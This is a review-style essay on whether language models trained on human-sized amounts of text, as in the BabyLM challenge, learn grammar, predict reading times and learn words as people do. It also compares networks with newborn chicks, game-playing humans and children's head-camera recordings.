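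Yedetore and colleagues think their results favour the view that children need a built-in preference for structure, but they leave two other explanations open. An untested general-purpose learner might succeed, or children might use clues missing from transcripts, such as tone of voice and what they see. Children's task is also harder in one respect, because they must first work out where one word ends and the next begins.

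The networks may also have done poorly because they had too little text. American children have heard about 10 to 33 million words by the age of three, 1.2 to 4 times as much as these networks were trained on. Later work makes this explanation less convincing. Bazin and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 10, 30 and 50 million words. It hardly did better than chance at forming questions with any of these amounts, although a child has heard roughly 50 million words by the age of five. Bazin and colleagues also mention similar tests from 2020 and 2025, but those networks were not trained on text meant for children.

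### Other constructions that models miss

Yang and colleagues built a set of 4,500 minimal pairs around constructions that linguists cite when they argue that children must have inborn knowledge of grammar. For example, English speakers accept "Who do you wanna invite?" but not "Who do you wanna win the race?", even though "Who do you want to win the race?" is fine. GPT-2 scored 65% overall when trained on 10 million words, 64% on 30 million and 69% on 50 million.

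Models also have trouble with complicated filler-gap dependencies, in which a question phrase belongs to a position later in the sentence. In "Which article did you file?", the phrase "which article" is the object of "file". Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested Yedetore and colleagues' networks on questions with two gaps. The table gives Bazin and colleagues' examples and scores.

| Construction | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Transformer | LSTM |
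|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | Which article did you file without reading? | Which article did you file the report without reading? | 31% | 49% |
| Across-the-board movement | Which article did you file and read? | Which article did you file and read the report? | 69% | 21% |

Scores of 31% and 21% are worse than guessing, so these networks usually rated the wrong sentence higher. The transformer did better on the second construction, but a model that had learned how gaps work should have done well on both.

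More text helps with grammar up to a point. In one family of models, BLiMP scores rose from 59% with a million words to 73% with 10 million and 80% with 100 million. Bazin and colleagues observe that models learn much of what they will learn from the first 10 million words. The areas of grammar where they still do badly after 10 million words tend not to improve much with ten times as much text. In those areas, raising the cap within the human range may make little difference to an ordinary model.

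### Conversation and keeping track of things

A child learns more than grammar from 100 million words. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to follow maxims, such as being truthful and relevant and saying as much as is needed. If someone asks where the milk is, the reply "I have two brothers" is grammatical but breaks the maxim of relevance. In a 2025 study, Askari and colleagues tested small models on examples that follow or violate such maxims. According to a summary by Charpentier and colleagues, models do better with more training text, but those trained on 100 million words fall well short of children.

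Another test describes objects being put into and taken out of numbered boxes, then checks whether the model gives the highest probability to the correct contents of a box. It offers five answers, so guessing scores 20%. In 2025, many models in the Strict track scored fairly high early in training, then dropped and rose again. The high early scores may reflect a shortcut that happens to favour the right answer, and are unlikely to show that the models were following the objects. One entrant improved results on this task by training a model to predict several upcoming words at once.

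### Models trained on one family's speech

The BabyLM corpus combines many sources, so it doesn't match what any one child hears. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) instead trained models on what individual children heard, using transcripts of videos recorded from the viewpoint of children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 families who spoke only English. The recordings capture only part of each child's experience. The average family provided about 142,000 tokens, or about a week of speech at 21,000 words a day, and all 20 together provided 2.8 million.

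Feng and colleagues tested four kinds of knowledge. The first test used grammatical minimal pairs. The second compared the models' judgements of how similar words are in meaning with people's. The third checked whether models apply what they know about a category to a new member, for example that an unfamiliar kind of bird has feathers. The fourth tested whether models can tell which everyday situations are plausible. These are the results for their larger version of GPT-2, averaged over five runs.

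| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Word similarity (correlation) | Categories | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Family with the most speech | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Guessing | – | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Grammar improves clearly with more speech, understanding of meaning improves a little, and world knowledge does not improve. GPT-BERT, the design that won in 2024, showed the same pattern.

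The small amount of data is one reason, but the content seems to matter too. Feng and colleagues also trained models on 10 to 200 million words of conversations between children and adults, written by GPT-4. These models' scores on all four tests rose steadily each time the amount of text grew by a given factor, and in most comparisons the rate of improvement differed from that for real family speech. Feng and colleagues suggest that the artificial conversations are richer and more varied. Families have little reason to say aloud what everyone in the room can see, and Feng and colleagues suspect that a child needs books and experiences outside the home to learn about the wider world.

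Models trained on speech from different families also varied in quality, even when the amounts of speech were similar. Pooling speech from several families helped only sometimes. With the training data held at about 730,000 tokens, GPT-2 scored 59.6% on grammar when trained on two families and 56.6% when trained on all 20. That difference is not much larger than the variation between runs.

Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of each training set to find out what makes some speech better for learning. The features that best predicted a model's scores included how strongly neighbouring words depend on each other and how varied the sequences of nouns, verbs and other word types are. With 175 features and only 25 training sets, some features will match the scores by chance, so these results are more leads for further work than findings.

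### Does realistic text help?

Bazin and colleagues found no consistent evidence that training a language model on more childlike language makes it better at what children learn, though it arguably should if the model learned as a child does. GPT-2 scored 61% on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of either conversations with children or Wikipedia. The 2024 winner's training text was only about 19% speech, and the 2025 Strict-Small winner's contained no speech to children.

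Realistic text had a clear advantage, though, on the constructions that Yang and colleagues tested. GPT-2 scored 65% after 10 million words of mainly transcribed speech and 49% after the same amount of Wikipedia. With 50 million words, the scores were 69% and 57%. BLiMP may be too easy or too broad to show the benefit, since any large body of English contains many examples of ordinary noun-verb agreement.

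Bazin and colleagues conclude from the weak overall effect that children and language models learn in different ways. Either their inductive biases differ, or children respond to something that models cannot capture, such as whether the speaker is the person who looks after them. One objection is that speech addressed to children may not matter so much to children either, since children of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia, hear very little of it. Bazin and colleagues answer that young children learn from speech of some kind, so at least the proportion of speech in the text should make a difference. But a transcript leaves out pauses, tone and gesture, so it is much closer to ordinary written text than speech is. Finding that a model learns about equally well from transcripts and written text is therefore weak evidence about how it would respond to speech itself.

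Adding pictures has not helped so far. In 2023 the entries that could use data other than text generally did worse than the Strict-Small models, which were trained on a tenth as many words, and in 2024 none of the image-and-text entries beat the organisers' baselines. Warstadt and colleagues infer that current designs are poor at combining different kinds of input. Children presumably benefit from seeing what people are talking about, but a network may need a different design to do the same.

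### Disputes about the tests

The human score on BLiMP depends on whether judges' answers are scored individually or pooled. Twenty paid judges each saw 335 of the 67,000 pairs, and an individual judge gave the expected answer a little under 90% of the time. When researchers pooled the answers, the score rose to 96%, which Bazin and colleagues think may be the more accurate standard. GPT-BERT's 86% is three points below the individual score and ten below the pooled one. The individual score shows how a typical person does on the test, but it includes slips of attention, so the pooled score is probably a better guide to what English speakers know.

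Bazin and colleagues also discuss the objection that minimal pairs are too easy for models, because a person can judge one sentence alone whereas the model only has to rank two. The best defence of minimal pairs is that the probability a model gives a sentence depends mostly on what the sentence means. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning removes most of that influence, so the difference between their probabilities is better evidence about grammar than either probability alone.

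Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on 100 million words or less do not consistently reach human level on any of the grammar tests they reviewed, and so do not show that syntax can be learned without a built-in bias for language. They don't claim that the models show such a bias is necessary. The BabyLM organisers could accept most of this. Bazin and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers never claimed to have refuted the case for inborn grammar, and Warstadt and Bowman had already argued that a model's failure is hard to interpret when the model lacks so much of what a child has.

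The organisers could also point out that the poor results on questions and gaps come from fairly standard networks. On BLiMP, a better design raised the score from 63% to 80% with the same 10 million words. If designs such as GPT-BERT made a similar gain on the rarer constructions, the failures described here would be due to the networks tested, not the amount of text. If they still failed, it would be more likely that a child relies on something that neither the text nor these designs provide.

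## Whether less training predicts human reading and word learning better

Learning more grammar cannot hurt a model's score on a grammar test, but a model can learn so much that it gets worse at predicting how people read. Reading times are therefore a good way to test whether human-likeness rises with experience, peaks and then falls, as the argument for human-sized training implies.

### Measuring the fit

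People take longer over long words and rare words, whatever the context. To find out what a language model adds, researchers fit two regressions to the same reading times. The baseline uses simple facts about each word, usually its length and frequency, and the fuller regression adds the model's surprisal. Reading-time fit is the gain in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a regression gives to the times people actually took:

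$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{baseline + surprisal}} - LL_{\text{baseline}}$$

A study of Spanish by Portillo López (2026), *From Exposure to Expectation*, shows how this works with real numbers. The data were 46,442 viewing times from 45 Chilean adults, and the surprisal came from mGPT, a model that covers 60 languages. Apart from adjustments for individual readers and words, the fitted equation for the time $t$ that someone spends looking at a word, in milliseconds, was

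$$\ln t = 5.451 + 0.0547\,L - 0.0293\,F + 0.0127\,S$$

where $L$ is the number of letters, $F$ is frequency on a scale where each step means ten times as common, and $S$ is surprisal in bits. Take two six-letter words that each occur about ten times in a million words, which is 4 on the frequency scale. If one has a surprisal of 2 bits in its sentence and the other 10 bits, the equation gives 295 milliseconds for the first and 327 for the second. The baseline gives both words the same time, so surprisal improves the fit if people really do look longer at the less expected word.

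Across all the viewing times, the gain in log-likelihood was about 84. In a simple regression of this size, that would reduce the unexplained variation by less than half a percent. The gain is far too large to be chance, but most of the variation in viewing times has nothing to do with surprisal. Researchers who rank models by fit are therefore comparing small differences in a small effect.

### The peak at two billion tokens

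Studies of this kind had conflicting results before 2023. Among small models that researchers had trained themselves, those that predicted text better also predicted reading better, but among large ready-made models, those that predicted text better predicted reading worse. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, looked for the point where the relationship reverses.

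Oh and Schuler used Pythia, a family of eight models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and saved copies of each during training. Oh and Schuler tested these copies on two sets of reading times. One came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, pressing a button for each word, and the other from the eye movements of ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials.

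Most of the models fit both sets of reading data best after 1,000 training steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. After that, they kept getting better at predicting text but worse at predicting reading. Model size made no systematic difference at the peak, but by the end of training, the larger a model was, the worse it fit. Oh and Schuler concluded that the amount of training data was mainly responsible.

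They also trained eight smaller models. Some peaked later, at around 2,000 steps, and then levelled off, perhaps because they lacked the capacity to learn the overly accurate predictions. The smallest never fit as well as slightly larger ones.

The figure of two billion tokens is rough because the developers saved copies at 512, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so the true peak could lie anywhere between about 1.1 and 4.2 billion. The baseline included word length and position but not word frequency, and Oh and Schuler accept that adding frequency might move the peak.

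### The peak and a human lifetime

Houghton and colleagues found about 1.5 tokens per word in the BabyLM corpus. At that ratio, 2.1 billion tokens is roughly 1.4 billion words. This is only an approximation, because Pythia splits text into tokens differently and was trained on different material.

An adult's lifetime total is even less certain, because the available rates come from children and students. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) reports that BabyLM's limits assume 2 to 7 million words a year. The higher estimate of 350 million words by college age averages 17.5 million a year over 20 years. The table extends these rates to age 80.

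| Amount of language | Words | Share of the Pythia peak |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM, smaller limit | 10 million | 0.7% |
| BabyLM, larger limit | 100 million | 7% |
| BabyLM, larger limit with all permitted repeats | 1 billion | 71% |
| 80 years at 2 million words a year | 160 million | 11% |
| 80 years at 7 million | 560 million | 40% |
| 80 years at 17.5 million | 1.4 billion | 100% |

The peak comes at about 14 times BabyLM's larger limit, an amount a person would reach only in old age, on the highest estimate. A 25-year-old would have had at most about 440 million words, less than a third of the amount at the peak. This is consistent with the case for human-sized training, which allows for a later peak in a less efficient learner. But a Pythia model stopped at a human amount of text would fit human reading less well than one trained for longer.

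### Rare words and a change inside the network

The leading explanation for the decline is that heavily trained models predict rare words too easily, as in the earlier example of the rare surname. Oh and Schuler suspected that most of the decline came from nouns and adjectives. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) describes later work by Oh, Yue and Schuler that points to rare words in particular. Models of different sizes learned in similar ways up to about two billion tokens. After that, only the larger ones went on to predict rare words with low surprisal.

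Aoyama and Wilcox doubt that two billion tokens is special in itself. They propose that the fit peaks when the network goes through a phase transition, a short period in which new abilities appear. The attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much each earlier word influences the next prediction, change during this period. Some heads start to copy from earlier text. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, such a head makes "Dalloway" more probable. Others begin to link words that depend on each other grammatically.

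To separate the two ideas, Aoyama and Wilcox trained small versions of GPT-2 with different batch sizes, which changes how many updates a network gets from the same number of tokens. The phase transition moved, and the peak in fit moved with it on three of the four sets of reading times. The fourth set, which has known errors, showed no such pattern. In the one- and two-layer models they studied most closely, the peak came at about 64 million tokens, or about 43 million words, which a child hearing 21,000 words a day would reach before age six. The fit of a model with no attention layers did not decline when the others' did.

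The evidence that the new heads cause the decline is weaker. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off heads one at a time to see whether the fit improved. In the smallest Pythia model, after two billion tokens of training, removing the heads that copied most improved the fit most, at least for the newspaper readers. In the GPT-2 models the relationship was usually the opposite, and none of the correlations remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

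Penalising the new behaviour throughout training worked better. Models with a penalty on grammatical links tended to fit human reading better than ordinary models by the end of training, while a penalty on copying had mixed effects. In most cases, neither penalty fully prevented the decline. The penalty on grammatical links also lowered scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar.

The two explanations are compatible, since earlier research suggests that networks start to memorise after the phase transition. But they have different consequences for an experience budget. If the timing depends on updates as well as tokens, a developer can shift the point in training when the model is most human-like by changing the batch size, without changing the amount of training text.

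### Doubts about the decline

Cotterell reviews several recent challenges to the finding. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) argue that the decline appears because researchers usually take a model's predictions from its last layer. They find that predictions from the middle layers of large models still match human reading well. Tsipidi and colleagues (2026) report that a model's early layers can be better than surprisal at predicting how long English readers look at a word when they first reach it, although the results in other languages were less consistent.

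If Kuribayashi and colleagues are right, a heavily trained model still contains human-like expectations at an intermediate stage, and a researcher could extract them without limiting the training data.

Two other recent studies also found the decline. One worry was that large models had already seen the test passages, which circulate online. Cotterell reports that Byung-Doh Oh and colleagues (2025) removed those passages from the training data and still found the decline. Lin and Schuler (2025) found the same trend using brain scans instead of reading times. From Cotterell's account, both results appear to concern predictions from the last layer, so they don't address Kuribayashi's point. Cotterell also leaves open whether models trained on conversation instead of web text would show the decline at all.

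### A more human memory, a worse fit

People lose the exact words of a sentence almost as soon as they have heard them, whereas a transformer can look back at every word in its window equally well. Many cognitive scientists have thought that forgetting helps children learn, because it directs them to nearby words and forces them to find patterns. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, built forgetting into a small transformer and trained it on the BabyLM corpus. They multiplied the attention to a token $d$ places back by

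$$B(d) = 1 - \left(\frac{d - E + 1}{n - E}\right)^{1/(e\alpha)} \quad \text{for } d \ge E$$

and left the nearest $E$ tokens untouched. Here $n$ is the length of the window, $\alpha$ sets how steeply memory fades, and $e$ is about 2.718. With their main settings of $E = 10$ and $\alpha = 2$, and a window of 256 tokens chosen for illustration, the network would keep 64% of its attention to the first token beyond the buffer, 28% at 50 tokens back and 17% at 100.

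Without the buffer, memory began to fade immediately, and the models learned worse and made many spelling errors because they lost track of the pieces of a single word. With the buffer, they predicted text slightly better than models with perfect memory and scored higher on BLiMP, by 1.0 point when trained on 10 million words and 2.3 points when trained on 100 million. For the main comparisons, Thamma and Heilbron trained ten pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same starting weights and saw the text in the same order.

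The forgetful models nevertheless predicted reading times worse. On the ten stories, log-likelihood fell by 176 with 10 million words and by 98 with 100 million. On the newspaper articles, it fell by 17 and 18, respectively.

Superhuman amounts of text cannot explain this, because both models in each pair trained on the same human-sized corpus. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain it either. The fit did worsen most on rare words, but the forgetful models showed no sign of the usual error of predicting that people read rare words faster than they do. The models went through the smaller corpus about 200 times, or roughly two billion words, which is 20 times what BabyLM's 2025 rules would allow. But both models in each pair did so, so repetition is unlikely to have caused the difference between them.

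Two other groups found that a preference for recent words improved the fit. Thamma and Heilbron point out that one of them added the preference after training and tuned it to reading times. The other used a method that treats each attention head differently and reaches much further back than human working memory. It is not yet clear which version of forgetting is closest to a reader's. Thamma and Heilbron call their own crude, since people forget some words much faster than others.

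In the same experiment, the models trained on 100 million words predicted human reading better than those trained on 10 million, most clearly for the newspaper articles. Within the range that BabyLM covers, more training text seems to make this kind of model a better predictor of human reading.

### What BabyLM's human-likeness score contains

In 2025 the BabyLM organisers began scoring models on human-likeness, separately from grammar and understanding. The best model in the 10-million-word track, MoEP, scored 31.5. The best baseline in the 100-million-word track, a version of GPT-BERT, scored 26.5, and no new model in that track beat it. Judging by these scores alone, the model trained on a tenth as much text was more human-like.

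MoEP and GPT-BERT are different designs, though. MoEP sends each token through only some of its modules. The organisers' baselines allow a closer comparison, because Charpentier and colleagues trained the same designs on both amounts of text.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, average of six results | 15.8 | 23.1 |
| GPT-BERT, best result | 18.9 | 26.5 |
| GPT-2 | 19.8 | 17.1 |
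| Best new model | 31.5 | 23.6 |

GPT-BERT became more human-like with more text in all six comparisons, but its network was also almost four times as large in the track with more text. GPT-2 kept the same design in both tracks and became slightly less human-like with more text. The scores therefore don't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

Human-likeness scores also depend on details of the model and the test. The GPT-BERT model scored 26.5 when it predicted the next word in the ordinary way, but 22.5 when the organisers tested it with a masked token. Two versions of AMLM, another entry in the smaller track, scored 26.7 and 8.4 for human-likeness, although their scores on language tasks were almost identical at 58.0 and 58.3.

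Charpentier and colleagues describe the tests but don't list which of them make up the human-likeness average. Four tests compare models directly with people on the past tenses of invented verbs, nouns formed from invented adjectives (such as "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity" from "cormasive"), reading times, and the order in which words are learned. All four scores are correlations, which, unlike percentages correct, can be negative. One entry that used images had an average of −9.3, so these four tests probably account for most or all of the score.

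Charpentier and colleagues say MoEP scored particularly high on word learning but give no figures for the separate tests. If the four tests count equally, MoEP's lead of 11.7 points over the best baseline in its track could come entirely from a word-learning correlation that was 0.47 higher, or from several smaller advantages. Either way, MoEP's score of 31.5 is not evidence that it reads like a person.

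Reading can hardly affect the total. In the organisers' plots of scores during training, the reading scores stay below about 0.1, so reading, as one of four equal parts, would add at most about 2.5 points. The plots also show no strong relationship between the reading scores and the number of words a model had seen. Charpentier and colleagues don't explain this. Part of the reason may be that the test uses only 205 sentences, which is not much for detecting such a small effect. Thamma and Heilbron used over 10,000 words of stories and 51,500 words of newspaper text, and they did see an improvement between 10 and 100 million words of training text.

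On the test with invented verbs, scores didn't change over the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to rise. The organisers suggest that models may move from memorising past tenses, or overusing a rule, to generalising properly. A cap of 10 million words would stop most models before that change.

### Learning words in a child's order

For BabyLM's word-learning test, researchers calculate a word's surprisal at many points in training and fit an S-shaped curve to the falling values. They use the curve to identify when the model has learned the word, then compare that point with parents' reports about their children.

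A model could do fairly well on this test just by learning common words first, because children tend to do the same. Such agreement wouldn't show that the model learns the way children do. Comparing particular words can reveal more. In a study by La Fiandra and colleagues, described by Charpentier and colleagues, children consistently produced indefinite determiners such as "a" first, while BabyLM models learned definite ones such as "the" earlier. Frequency and predictability seem to explain the models' order but not the children's.

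Portillo López tested whether surprisal, which predicts adult reading, also predicts when children learn words. The study covers 225 Spanish nouns that children learned between 16 and 30 months of age, according to their parents. Portillo López counted how often adults used each noun in about 136,000 words of recorded speech to seven children. Three language models were used to calculate each noun's surprisal, both in real remarks to children and in a fixed sentence, "la mamá cogió el ___" ("mom picked up the ___").

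Children learned common nouns earlier, with a correlation of −0.59 between frequency and age of learning. Frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variation in age of learning. Adding surprisal raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points, and none of the six surprisal measures made a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. Children learned less predictable nouns later, but almost entirely because those nouns were also rarer.

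The same mGPT surprisal predicted adult viewing times beyond the effects of word frequency and length, even when the model had only the previous three words as context. So the weak result for children was not simply due to a poor model of Spanish or to the short test sentence.

Portillo López does not claim to have proved that surprisal matters more for reading than for learning. After allowing for frequency and length, the correlation was 0.20 for reading and 0.14 for learning in the fixed sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger and more reliable for real remarks to children. The ages at which children learned the words come from parents' reports. The current version of the paper corrects errors in the first version, which changed one of the conclusions.

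All three models had trained mainly on adult text, and Portillo López did not vary the amount, so the study does not show what effect a cap would have. As a next step, Portillo López recommends giving BabyLM models both the reading test and the word-learning test. A capped model might match children better because it has read less, or because its training text is closer to what they hear.

### One budget or several

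The measures point to different amounts of training, and some to no amount at all.

| Comparison with people | Amount of training that matches best |
|---|---|
| Reading times, Pythia | about 1.4 billion words |
| Reading times, GPT-2 with one or two layers | about 43 million words |
| Reading times, Thamma and Heilbron's models | 100 million words rather than 10 million |
| BabyLM human-likeness, GPT-BERT | 100 million words rather than 10 million |
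| BabyLM human-likeness, GPT-2 | 10 million words rather than 100 million |
| Past tenses of invented verbs | more than 10 to 50 million words |

The two peaks in reading fit are more than thirty times apart, even though they come from the same measure applied to different networks. They support the general prediction that human-likeness rises and then falls, but they cannot be used to identify a human amount of text because their positions depend on depth and batch size. Testing Linzen's hope that better designs will peak nearer the human budget would require keeping the batch size fixed, since the peak might otherwise move for reasons unrelated to the design's efficiency.

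Choosing a budget because it gives the best fit to reading data would also be risky. Cotterell wants the choice of model to be independent of reading data, and he notes that researchers often compare many models on such data and then adopt the one that fits best. Choosing the best saved copy from a training run raises the same problem, though he considers it mild. At the extreme, researchers have trained models directly on reading times, and a good fit from such a model is weak evidence of how much language a reader has encountered. A budget based on counts of what people hear and read avoids this circularity, even if the resulting model fits their reading times less well.

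## Tests that give machines and living learners the same experience

A person hears 100 million words from other people, in particular places and for particular reasons, while a language model gets only the words. When the two behave differently, the cause could be what they learned from or how they learn. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out that almost all comparisons of animals and machines have this problem. They argue that researchers should raise both in the same environment and then give both the same test.

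If a machine and an animal have the same experience but behave differently, the learners must differ, and capping the machine's experience won't remove that difference. Zador's argument about inherited wiring suggests that such differences will be common. If the two behave the same way, the machine started out close enough to the animal for that task. This alone wouldn't show that a cap made the machine more lifelike, since the machine might behave the same way after much more training.

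### Ninety unfamiliar games

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues gave people and programs the same 90 simple video games, each with four to six levels. Three hundred people took part, and twenty played each game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours changed from player to player, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by sight. The researchers told players which keyboard keys they could press and asked them to try to work out how each game worked. People generally finished a game within 1,000 actions.

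One of the programs was DDQN, a variant of DQN. Another, EMPA, starts with some of the assumptions that people bring to a game, such as that objects of the same kind behave alike and affect each other only on contact. It works in a cycle:

1. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to find the set of rules that best explains what it has seen. The rules cover how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game.
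2. It looks for contacts it has not yet seen, such as touching a new kind of block, and makes causing them a goal.
3. It simulates the game under its best current rules to find moves that reach this goal or win the level.

Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of a game's levels that a player won by the number of levels won per step. For a player who wins $w$ of a game's $n$ levels in $s$ steps, this is

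$$\kappa = \frac{w}{n} \times \frac{w}{s}$$

In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN won the first level as fast as people did, but it needed 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won a third in a million. If we take 1,000 steps for EMPA and 250,000 for DDQN, their efficiencies are

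$$\frac{5}{5} \times \frac{5}{1{,}000} = 0.005 \qquad\qquad \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{2}{250{,}000} = 0.0000032$$

which makes EMPA about 1,600 times as efficient. Over all the games, EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 and did better than they did on about two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

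DDQN also explored differently from people and EMPA. People and EMPA went straight to particular objects, found out what each kind did, and then touched mostly the useful ones. DDQN spent most of its time bumping into neutral objects such as walls, because these were the most common. People usually touched a deadly kind of object only a few times in a whole game, whereas DDQN typically touched one hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid it.

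A cap of 1,000 steps would have stopped DDQN while it was still moving mostly at random, so it would have behaved nothing like a person with the same amount of practice. Newer agents would probably do better, but even the Atari 100k benchmark allows a hundred times as many steps. Capping steps also doesn't equalise how much players learn from each one, because a person who touches a new object learns more than an agent that hits the same wall again.

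EMPA's resemblance to people came from its starting assumptions, but these suited the games unusually well. Tsividis and colleagues gave it a list of objects and their positions, while people had to make sense of a screen. It also described possible rules in the programming language the games were written in. The researchers say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. EMPA could also move faster than people and never overlooked an available action. Unlike people, it sometimes kept looking for other ways to win after finding one, because it lacked the information that games almost always have only one.

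### Chicks that have seen one object

Researchers can't control everything a human baby sees, but they can with chicks, which can walk on their first day. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared networks with 35 chicks from an earlier experiment by Justin Wood, one of the team. The chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone for two weeks in a chamber with screens on two walls.

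In the first week, the only object a chick saw was a computer-generated shape that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on an object they see early in life, meaning they learn to recognise it and stay near it. In the second week, one screen sometimes showed this shape and the other an unfamiliar one. A chick passed a trial if it spent more time near the familiar shape.

The test was hard because the familiar shape usually appeared from a new angle, while the unfamiliar one appeared from the angle the chick had grown up with. So on most trials, the picture of the unfamiliar shape was closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen before. The chicks still did well across all 12 ranges of angles.

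For the networks, Pandey and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what a virtual agent saw as it moved around. They trained each network on unlabeled images from a chamber like one chick's. They then froze the network, trained a simple classifier to tell the two shapes apart using the network's output, and tested the classifier on angles it had not been trained on. After 10,000 images, networks using five different learning methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

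Some of this ability existed before training. Convolutional networks, the type used here, have a built-in bias that suits images, and an untrained one with 34 layers scored 76.1%. An untrained four-layer network scored only 52.5%, but reached 77.2% after learning to give similar descriptions to images seen within a fraction of a second of each other. Transformers, which lack this bias, also matched the chicks, as *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) had found.

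The networks that learned from the order of images also tended to make more errors at the angles that were harder for the chicks. Apart from the smallest transformer, these networks matched the chicks' average pattern at least as well as a typical chick did. The comparison covered only 12 ranges of angles, but it goes against the idea that a network and an animal with the same input will always learn different things.

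The classifier had help that the chicks lacked, because it trained on labeled images of the shapes, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The networks still beat chance when the classifier trained on only one range. In another test, without labels, most of the networks that learned from the order of images reconstructed the familiar shape more accurately than the unfamiliar one.

The networks did not need the chamber's restricted images to learn this skill. Pandey and colleagues also trained networks on the same number of images from cameras that adults wore during everyday activities. Some did better and some did worse than the networks trained on images from the chamber, but overall performance was similar.

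It is also unclear whether the chicks and networks had equal amounts of experience. If an animal's visual system learns from ten images a second, as some researchers suggest, a chick that sleeps half the time takes in about three million images in its first week. The networks had at most 80,000 distinct images, far fewer than a chick. But the transformers from 2023 went through theirs 100 times, so if repeats count, they had eight million images, more than twice as many as a chick.

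### Agents that explore the chamber themselves

The networks in these studies learned from images that someone else had collected. Pak and colleagues instead put 312 learning agents into copies of the chamber and let them move around by themselves. The agents received no outside reward, but each had a form of built-in curiosity that rewarded it for seeing something new or hard to predict.

| | Chicks | Agents |
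|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar shape, with a blank screen as the alternative | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the shape from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar shape, which looked more like the picture they had seen in training. They seem to have learned how the object looked in one view, but not its shape. The chicks also behaved much like one another, while agents with the same design in the same chamber behaved very differently from one another.

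The agents trained for about a million steps, so they may have had less experience than the chicks. Their vision networks also had only two layers. Pak and colleagues note that networks of this kind can learn to recognize the shape from new angles when the task involves only watching, so the vision network may not be the main problem.

The agents' curiosity is a likelier cause. Imprinting draws a chick back to something familiar, while curiosity sends an agent toward something new. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) reports that curious agents imprint only if their learning stops after a certain period. If it continues, they keep looking for things they can't predict. Pak and colleagues did stop the learning before the test, but curiosity had still determined where the agents went during training. More or less time in the chamber would not have given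 them a chick's attachment to the first thing it sees.

### What a child's head camera records

Language models trained on the speech of individual families learned almost nothing about the world, perhaps because families rarely describe what everyone can see. Cameras worn on children's heads can record some of what the speech leaves out. The SAYCam collection contains such recordings from three children aged about 6 to 32 months. Orhan, Gupta and Lake count 221 hours from one child, 141 from another and 137 from the third in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020).

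According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), the cameras ran for about two hours a week. A toddler awake for ten hours a day has 70 waking hours a week, so the recordings cover about 3% of each child's waking time. If a model learns something from them, it can't be because it had more experience than the child.

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a model, CVCL, to learn words from one child's recordings. Each training example paired a video frame with a remark made at about the same time, and the model learned to give matching frames and remarks similar internal representations. This is difficult because adults often mention things that are out of view or surrounded by clutter. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a built-in bias toward treating the scene as separate objects. It scored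 2.6 percentage points higher than CVCL on a test of choosing the picture that goes with a word. Most of the earlier work used only part of one child's recordings. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much data and included all three recorded children.

Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, trained general-purpose models on one child's recordings. Models trained on video recognised objects more accurately than models trained on still images from the same recordings. The video models could also learn to recognise actions from a few labelled examples.

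Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used a newer collection, BabyView, with 868 hours of video from 34 children, or about three months of waking life. Their model receives one complete video frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. To do this well, it has to infer what has moved. The researchers can then use it to find objects without training it on labelled examples. They shift a small patch of the picture and see which other parts move with it in the model's prediction, since these probably belong to the same object.

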